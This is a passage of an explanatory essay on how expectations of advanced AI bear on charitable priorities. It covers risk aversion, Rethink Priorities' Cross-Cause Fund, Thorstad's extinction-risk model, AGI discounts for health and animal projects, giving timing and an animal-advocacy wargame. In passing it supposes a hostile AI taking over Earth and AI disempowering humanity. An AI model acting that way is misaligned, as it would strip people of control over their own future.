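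Attitudes to risk also change the ranking. Suppose a donor can choose between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, 12 against 9.9, but many donors would reject it because they would almost certainly save nobody. A donor who dislikes making no difference, or doing harm, will value existential risk work less for the same reason. In the researchers' models, even a slight aversion of this kind made a project worse than doing nothing if any effect it had was 45% likely to be harmful. Projects stayed worthwhile under mild aversion when that likelihood was 10%. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world will rate existential risk work more highly.

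Donors' dislike of making no difference is harder to defend if they care only about the people helped, who benefit equally no matter who pays. If a thousand donors each back a different long shot, some of the projects will probably succeed. This argument is weaker for AI safety, because a single catastrophe could make all the projects fail together.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* introduced a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among eight existing funds. The model scored each fund under fourteen worldviews, which differed over animals, the far future and risk. It then allocated an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it received money. Because there is no agreed way to combine worldviews, the final split was a weighted average of the results from nine methods. According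 to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the organisation favours methods that resemble a negotiation between worldviews, because they stop one extreme view from determining how the whole budget is spent.

Animal welfare received 46%, which the commenter Chris Leong found hard to accept given how fast AI was advancing. Another reader objected that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human health, and AI risk twice as much. Rethink Priorities attributes the large share for animals to their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. It argues against putting everything into AI because many AI projects are speculative, people are suffering now, and even a little risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours spreading the money.

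The fund accounted for AI by cutting the estimated cost-effectiveness of everything except AI safety by 40%. The cut covered both the chance of catastrophe and the chance that AI would make other work pointless. Marcus Davis, the organisation's chief executive, said in the comments that he chose 40% after informally asking several people, including some at AI labs. He added that raising the cut to 90% would not give much more to AI safety, and would reduce total funding for catastrophic risks because the cut also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear war.

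This result, which suggests that a donor who becomes much more worried about AI should hardly change the split, partly reflects the model's design. If an animal fund is rated a hundred times as highly as an AI fund under some worldview, cutting its rating by 90% still leaves it ten times as high, so that worldview's share of the money is spent in the same way. Davis thought it would matter more to separate the ways AI could affect each cause and to consider when those effects would come. A later version of the model, in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, does some of this by giving each fund its own multiplier, which can exceed 1 if AI is likely to make the work more effective, and by handling extinction separately.

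The animal figures also rest on judgement. Laura Duffy, a researcher on the project, explained one of them in the discussion of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, which reported the first grants, worth over $700,000. To estimate how many hens a dollar frees from cages, she started with an outside evaluator's range of 2 to 44 and a campaign group's own figure of 2. She multiplied the group's figure by 6 to 15 because it did not account for speeding up reform, then cut the result by 70% as "a rough guess" at how much less the next dollar would achieve. Combining this with the evaluator's range gave about 10 hens per dollar. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, although investigators can measure some of the results by counting cages.

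Nick Laing, who had defended the movement's global health work against MacAskill, worried about who was making such choices. He asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the people Laing listed were not the main contributors and that the project's leader had started in global health. He also said that advocates of every cause had accused the organisation of favouring the others, and asked Laing to name specific assumptions that were wrong. Laing answered that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices can favour one cause even if each choice is defensible, and that balance matters more because no other group does this work. Laing himself thought animals should get far more of the movement's money.

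Vasco Grilo pointed out that the short quiz that lets donors build their own split had no option giving a shrimp less than 0.1% of a human's weight, apart from one that ignored animals entirely. Weighting by number of neurons would give a shrimp about a millionth of a human's weight. Davis said that donors with detailed views could use the advanced version, but the default answers still leave out many people who give animals a little weight.

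### Thorstad's challenge to the long-term case

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to prevent it than they suppose. His simplest model assumes that each century of human life has the same value, v, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is then (1−r)^i, and summing over all future centuries gives an expected value of v(1−r)/r. The future is therefore worth as much as four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

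If someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risk unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The gain is the product of the two, f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk. The higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also shortens the future they would be saving. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

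This is a strong objection to the claim that cutting extinction risk is worth astronomically more than anything else. It is a much weaker objection to the case based on people alive today, and Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for their benefits to present people alone. Even a single century of human life has great value. If $1 billion removed one part in 4,000 of this century's risk, the gain in his model would be a 4,000th of a century for 8.2 billion people, or about 200 million years of life. Saving 200,000 children from malaria would give them about 12 million years.

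Defenders of the long-term case reply that risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technology it hasn't yet learned to control. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple constant-risk model. The gain is this large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, the gain falls to a tenth of a century, because humanity probably won't survive to reach the safer period.

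Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, so soon, partly because later technology may be more dangerous than today's. He finds that those who hope humanity will become wiser say little about how this would cut risk by the huge factor they need. Others argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, but Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also aim one at Earth. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but he sees little reason to think a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile AI that had taken over Earth.

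Some of Thorstad's opponents respond that a high risk lasting thousands of years also needs an explanation. Thorstad sets aside, as too complex for the paper, the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This argument matters most to people with short timelines, who could expect the danger to last decades instead of centuries. They still need a reason to think risk would stay low after AGI, which an early arrival date does not provide.

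Thorstad has also doubted elsewhere that AI will rapidly improve itself, partly because new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. If he is right, AI is less likely either to end the dangerous period suddenly or to take over suddenly. AI progress through early 2026 was faster than sceptics such as Berger had expected, which is evidence against a general slowdown. It is weaker evidence of self-improvement, because companies can also speed up progress by buying more chips and hiring more people. A better test is whether AI's own contributions to research grow faster than the research gets harder.

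### Tiny chances and ordinary ones

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize outweighs any certain good, however small the chance of winning it. Matthews objected to this view in 2015 when he attacked the argument from 10^52 future people. The worry also applies to actual estimates, since the mere possibility of fast expansion into space dominated the 2023 model's results. A donor who follows that reasoning will allocate all their money based on the least reliable numbers in the calculation.

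People worried about near-term AI reply that the danger is not remote. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and he attributed a large part of that risk to AI. People buy insurance and wear seat belts to protect against much smaller risks.

The reply is right about the chance of catastrophe, but a donor's chance of preventing it is far smaller. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.0024 percentage points, a gift of $1,000 has about one chance in 41 billion of saving humanity. The same $1,000 spent on nets has about a one in five chance of saving a child. Still, small individual chances are common in collective efforts, such as voting, and a movement that spends billions can have a much larger effect than any of its members. This version of the argument also counts only people alive today, so the benefit can't grow indefinitely to make up for ever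 smaller odds.

One can therefore put AI ahead of global health without longtermism, given confidence that AI work reduces the risk by at least a few thousandths of a percentage point per $1 billion. Putting AI ahead of the best animal campaigns requires a larger effect, unless one gives hens little weight. In the 2023 comparison, AI work would have to be nearly sixty times as effective to match those campaigns as to match nets. Longtermism is one way to close that gap. Duffy confirmed that in the Cross-Cause Fund's model, work on catastrophic risks scores very highly, all else being equal, if effects more than 500 years away get meaningful weight. But the cheapest ways to help animals may be fully funded before the money from AI fortunes runs out. Rethink Priorities thinks global health can absorb more money than animal welfare while remaining highly cost-effective, so the largest donors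 may often be choosing between AI and health.

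## What near-term AGI would do to the value of global health and animal work

To allow for AI, the first model behind the Cross-Cause Fund cut the value of all work outside AI safety by the same 40%. But short timelines probably affect some projects much more than others. Pain relief delivers its benefit within days, while an extra year of schooling raises earnings for decades, most of which might come after AGI. Tristan Cook drew this distinction in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022), a post for people who work on or donate to global health or animal welfare.

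Cook calls an intervention fast if it has most of its effect immediately. A slow one also helps in its first year but keeps producing benefits for many years, as animal welfare laws and education do. Cook thinks most of the best projects in global health and animal welfare are slow.

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and that a project's benefits stop mattering after that because AGI will have made everyone either rich or dead. If the benefits are spread evenly over the next L years and the median arrival date is M years away, the expected share that comes before AGI is (1 − 2^(−L/M)) ÷ (0.693 × L/M). With a 5-year median, a project whose benefits last one year keeps about 93% of its value, and one whose benefits last 20 years keeps about 34%. With a 30-year median, the figures are about 99% and 80%. If the 20-year project looked twice as good as the one-year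 project before accounting for AGI, it would stay well ahead with the 30-year median but fall behind with the 5-year one.

Cook's own model also allowed for investment returns and for the chance of a year's warning before AGI. In one example, the best fast project did five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Moving the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030 increased the optimal spending on fast projects. Cook built the model for illustration and warned that it was sensitive to its inputs, but if benefits do end with AGI, it is hard to dispute that shorter timelines favor fast projects.

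Cook also suggested that funders prepare to spend everything on fast projects if they get a warning. Jackson Wagner replied in the comments on Cook's post that a funder who was convinced AGI was close and rushed to buy short-lived improvements, instead of trying to influence what was coming, "almost seems like parody". Cook agreed that dumping money at the last minute was "a bit silly", but still favoured spending faster. Wagner's objection applies well to a large funder, but is weaker for people who see no way to influence AI. One such person, a biologist with no technical skills in AI safety, asked in ScienceMon (2025), *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, whether to give aggressively to global health while it could still help. Wagner answered that anybody giving to effective health charities was doing something admirable.

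### Benefits that outlast AGI

The assumption that benefits end with AGI is more plausible for extra income than for lives saved. If AGI makes everyone rich, someone who received cash in 2027 may be no better off in 2040 than a neighbour who did not, but AGI can't bring back a child who died of malaria in 2027.

Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly five years, and a child saved today would live another sixty years without it. If the benefits end when AGI arrives, saving the child is worth five years of life. If there is instead a 20% chance that AGI kills everyone and an 80% chance that life expectancy stays the same, it is worth 49 years. If the survivors also live twenty years longer, it is worth 65, more than if AGI never came. The value of saving a life falls severely only if the chance of catastrophe is very high. At 90%, with no gain in life expectancy, it is about ten years.

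Cleo Nardo argues that donors who expect superintelligence soon should prefer saving lives to raising incomes. Nardo compares spending $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia with giving $1,000 to each of five families in Kenya. A donor who was indifferent between them before thinking about superintelligence should now save the child, because the child may live much longer and better than the donor had assumed.

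Raising the incomes of the poor keeps more of its value if the gains from an AI boom are slow to reach them. A commenter on *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health?* wanted evidence of legal and social changes that would spread those gains before giving up on slower programmes. The commenter added that the programmes' planners probably already expect substantial economic growth over the next thirty years, so faster growth late in that period may change their estimates little.

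### Spending on health before AGI

Short timelines can also give a reason to spend more on global health soon. In the largest example, Coefficient Giving decided in July 2026 to raise that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and explained the decision in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The new sum nearly doubles the total it had previously committed to those recommendations over a decade.

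Its main reason was that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, and from other donors. It wants to spread spending more evenly so that the cheapest ways of saving lives get funded each year. For example, if the last grant this year buys a year of healthy life for $50, and the last grant in a better-funded year would buy one for $150, spending $1 million now instead of then gains about 13,000 years of healthy life. Spending now also gives charities time to hire staff and expand before the larger sums arrive.

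Transformative AI was a secondary reason for the funder to spend faster on global health. If the transition goes safely, the world could become massively richer and need less global health giving, so a fixed health budget should be spent sooner. This argument is about when to spend the health budget and leaves open how much should go to AI instead. The funder's leaders have different AI timelines. Their third reason was that Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster.

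To spend this much, Coefficient Giving halved its funding bar for global health from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. A dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health grants, it will pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, compared with about $50 before. The bar was also at this level in 2022 and 2023. GiveWell had lowered its own bar earlier in the year, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. It estimated in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that this might allow about $90 million of grants that it would not otherwise have made. Coefficient Giving put its own new bar at roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, which is below GiveWell's bar of 6, so moving more of its money to GiveWell still looked like an improvement.

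GiveWell has been preparing for larger budgets. It expanded its research team from 38 to 79 people in two years, and by mid-2026 it had committed almost as much as the $418 million it granted in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge and acknowledges that the future money may never come. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the amount is the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share that goes to charity soon, and the share of those donations that goes to global health. If each were half what Coefficient Giving expects, only an eighth of the money would arrive. It thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

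If the money does not arrive, the children vaccinated in 2026 will still have benefited. But Coefficient Giving will have bought years of healthy life at $100 each when it could have waited and bought more at $50 each, and charities that hired for growth may have to shrink.

### Investing now and giving later

MacAskill reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an interview about early-stage research at the institute where he works, he argues that most charitable money should be spent during the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. He thinks donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. By then AI workers could do much of the work that charities now struggle to hire people to do,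 and donors who act quickly could find "crazy philanthropic bargains". He thinks this case is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that donors who wait may lose their charitable intentions, and that charities may need years of real-world learning that AI labour cannot speed up.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5% of a charitable budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, writing for the funding platform Manifund, proposed 30% to 50%. Many future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow too. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of all the funding in a field today. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the same donor will have $10 billion in a field that receives $1 trillion a year, or 1% of the total. In a passage quoted in the comments,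 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers" because by the time the saved money is spent, people may be dead, or may have won and have plenty of money.

Carol N traced part of the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. Someone who cares most about improving those futures has more reason to wait than someone who wants to prevent extinction, though neither goal has much to do with preventing malaria.

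For a health donor, waiting to give makes sense only if people will still need help later and money can still buy it. Suppose $5,000 saves a life today and investments grow tenfold. If saving a life then costs $25,000, and there is a 50% chance that money will be useless, the $50,000 saves one life in expectation, the same as giving $5,000 today. In the discussion of ScienceMon's question, CalebMaresca described a world in which saving would do better because AI replaces most human labour, wealth depends on what people owned beforehand, and billions of people without savings need help. Cook thought that money would probably not be useful after AGI, because people would most likely be dead or disempowered. Health donors who expect either extinction or abundance should therefore give sooner, while those who expect lasting inequality have some reason to invest.

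### How AI could change global health work

Even if AGI leaves poverty in place, it may change what the poor need from charities. Coefficient Giving invited proposals on this subject in June 2026. One possibility its programme officer Deena Mousa raises in the announcement (Mousa 2026, *Coefficient Giving RFP*) is that AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years. AI might find promising drugs quickly, while laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing stay slow. The poor would then wait for approval and delivery rather than for discoveries.

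Some slow projects would become more valuable in that world, the reverse of Cook's discount. Trial sites and regulatory agencies in poor countries take years to build, but if AI produces many new medicines, a site that opens in 2030 could be worth far more than it would be without AI. AGI's effect on a project's value depends on whether it makes the project's benefits redundant or increases demand for them.

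Mousa also described a world in which AI closes the usual route out of poverty. Many countries grew richer by selling cheap labour abroad, first in factories and later in services such as call centres. If AI does that work, manufacturing may return to rich countries and foreign investment may fall. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, which expected to benefit from their many young workers, could have too few jobs and too little tax revenue to pay for health care.

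The funder offered grants of up to $10 million. Its examples included quarterly tracking of job losses in outsourcing, planning an international institution to bring AI's benefits to the poor, and starting an organisation to work on access to AI-discovered drugs. It did not intend these grants for work on extinction risk, which has its own fund, or for charities that simply use AI in clinics and schools, which it funds separately.

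AI can make a project such as schooling cheaper, but the project's slow benefits still have to be discounted. In the discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025), Tobias Häberli pointed to two trials of AI tutors in Africa. In the Ghanaian trial, students with an AI maths tutor improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, compared with 2.12 points for students without one, although a quarter of the students had dropped out of the study. But much of the value of schooling comes from later earnings, and AI may replace the jobs that would have provided them.

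Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026) that most funders outside AI are preparing eagerly for donations from AI fortunes but have not started this kind of planning for AGI itself. Conrad compares this with 2024, when global health funders knew that Donald Trump had about a 50% chance of winning but were still largely unprepared for the cuts to American aid. A commenter found it odd to accept short timelines and not consider moving to AI work. Conrad agreed, but expected most grantmakers to stay in fields they know, and wanted those who stay to plan better.

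### What animal advocates could do

The discount is especially large for animal campaigns, because many take years to help any animals. Suppose a company takes five years to fulfil a cage-free pledge, which then helps hens for ten years. Under the earlier example's assumptions, the pledge keeps about 80% of its value if the median AGI date is 30 years away, but only 27% if it is five years away.

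Jamie Harris, who worked on farmed animals for years before moving toward AI, sets out the alternatives in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025) and rejects only the option of carrying on as usual without thinking about AI. In Harris's view, advocates can reasonably keep their plans if they have considered the evidence and expect AGI much later, or if they are unusually well placed to help should it come late.

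Advocates who believe they can't predict or influence what AI does to animals could concentrate on quick gains. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter, which is usually working six to eight months after an agreement. Larger reforms take longer. According to *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (2025), by a forum member called Hazo, farmers may need years to build cage-free barns, and breeders need several generations of birds to supply slower-growing chickens. A campaigner replied in the comments that breeders had already built up much of the stock, so expansion now takes a year or two. The campaigner added that a better breed helps a chicken much more than a more humane slaughter does, which could make a slower reform the better choice even for someone with short timelines.

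Harris was least optimistic about quick gains, because abolishing factory farming before transformative AI arrives might matter more than reducing suffering for a few years. A more ambitious option is to prepare for changes driven by AI. For example, AI might make cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, cheaper than meat from animals, so advocates could try to stop governments from banning it before then. Advocates could also build capacity by training staff or saving money for a critical moment, which requires less confidence about what will happen. Harris also considered switching to work on the welfare of AI systems or on AI safety as a whole.

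A month earlier, Lizka and West, who mostly work on AI, had examined similar ideas for the campaign group Anima International. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025) tentatively concluded that radical changes to the animal welfare field were not yet warranted, because the pair had found few projects ready to absorb much money. But they wanted existing campaigns to discount future benefits heavily and suggested, as a crude rule, ignoring any benefits more than ten years away. One analysis of Anima's work in Poland had assumed that corporate pledges would matter for about 37 years. A discount that Lizka and West thought better reflected AI reduced this to nine years.

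Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, asked why benefits after AGI should count for almost nothing. He imagined six futures for a McDonald's pledge to buy cage-free eggs. In three of them the pledge no longer matters, because humans are gone, food has changed completely or nobody wants McDonald's. In the other three it still matters, because the company survives the upheaval, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or AGI never comes. Bollard did not find the first three obviously more likely. West replied that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and that an upheaval in the whole economy would give them a much stronger excuse. Zdgroff, the AI worker from the 80,000 Hours debate, thought there was a more than 50% chance that AGI's impact would be less radical or more than ten years away. On that view, it is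 a mistake to ignore all benefits after ten years, though it still makes sense to discount them somewhat.

### Whether factory farming would survive

For animal advocates, the value of preparing for AI-driven change depends on whether there would still be farms to campaign about. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026), Michael Dickens argues that either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence changes the world so radically that factory farming does not survive in any recognisable form. He finds it implausible that AI would make cultivated meat cheap but leave today's farm lobbies and food laws intact. If he is right, advocates who prepare for a long fight over cultivated meat after AGI are preparing for something that won't happen.

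According to *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, there is only a 32% chance that AI would end factory farming if humans continue to exist as they are now. This estimate multiplies an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible by a 40% chance that people then mostly eat it or another substitute. The second figure is low because AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too. If a year's supply of either kind of meat cost about $10, people would buy the one they preferred, and few currently say they prefer cultivated meat. West objected to the assumption that humans continue as they are now. He expects biological humans to be a minor force after transformative AI, perhaps as the Amish are today, so their tastes would matter much less.

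Lizka and West worried more about laws that keep farms running after they have lost their purpose. The US government already buys surplus farm products, and a future version of that policy could pay for animals nobody eats. They recommended looking for ways to prevent such laws, though they knew of no concrete opportunities. They also thought wild animals might account for most animal suffering after AGI, because people would keep them around for sentimental reasons.

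Harris's other main option was to influence the values of AI systems, or of the people who control them. Advocates could write training data that favours animals, press AI companies to include animals in the principles they give their models, or get jobs at those companies. Harris warned that clumsy attempts could alienate AI researchers or make models so preachy about animals that the public turned against them. Lizka and West doubted that changes to today's models would carry over to much more powerful ones, and feared that some changes might do harm if they did carry over. West's example was a rule against altering any creature's genes, which sounds kind but could prevent people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain. Both were more positive about teaching AI systems general moral principles than specific rules about hens.

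### Testing the strategies in a wargame

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour exercise in Warsaw in September 2025, in which 19 leaders of the animal movement tested whether their usual strategies would hold up against rapid AI progress and international conflict. Participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates, funders and the media. The scenario began in January 2029. In the scenario, China was exporting a cheap AI-run system for raising caged chickens, and American companies developed AGI halfway through.

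The advocates' usual campaigns achieved little. A mass campaign against the Chinese system in Africa barely affected consumers, who wanted cheap and reliable food. The United States banned cultivated meat in the first round, and adoption there never recovered. Other countries invested in meat alternatives to protect their food supplies. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture and briefly succeeded, but once AGI could replace them, the government ordered the company to fire them. Friendships with AI employees were more useful, and some of those employees grew rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars.

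Sentient Futures concluded that opportunities would open and close too quickly for long campaigns, and that advocates should build relationships with AI companies and connect their cause to food security. But the organisers had adapted the game from an exercise about the AI race, and every run ended with the United States and China close to war, so the setting may have kept animals from getting attention whatever the advocates did. The organisers said they would make players spend more of their moves on animals next time. One participant thought the animal groups had been "woefully underprepared", so some of the failures may have come from poor planning rather than from the strategies.
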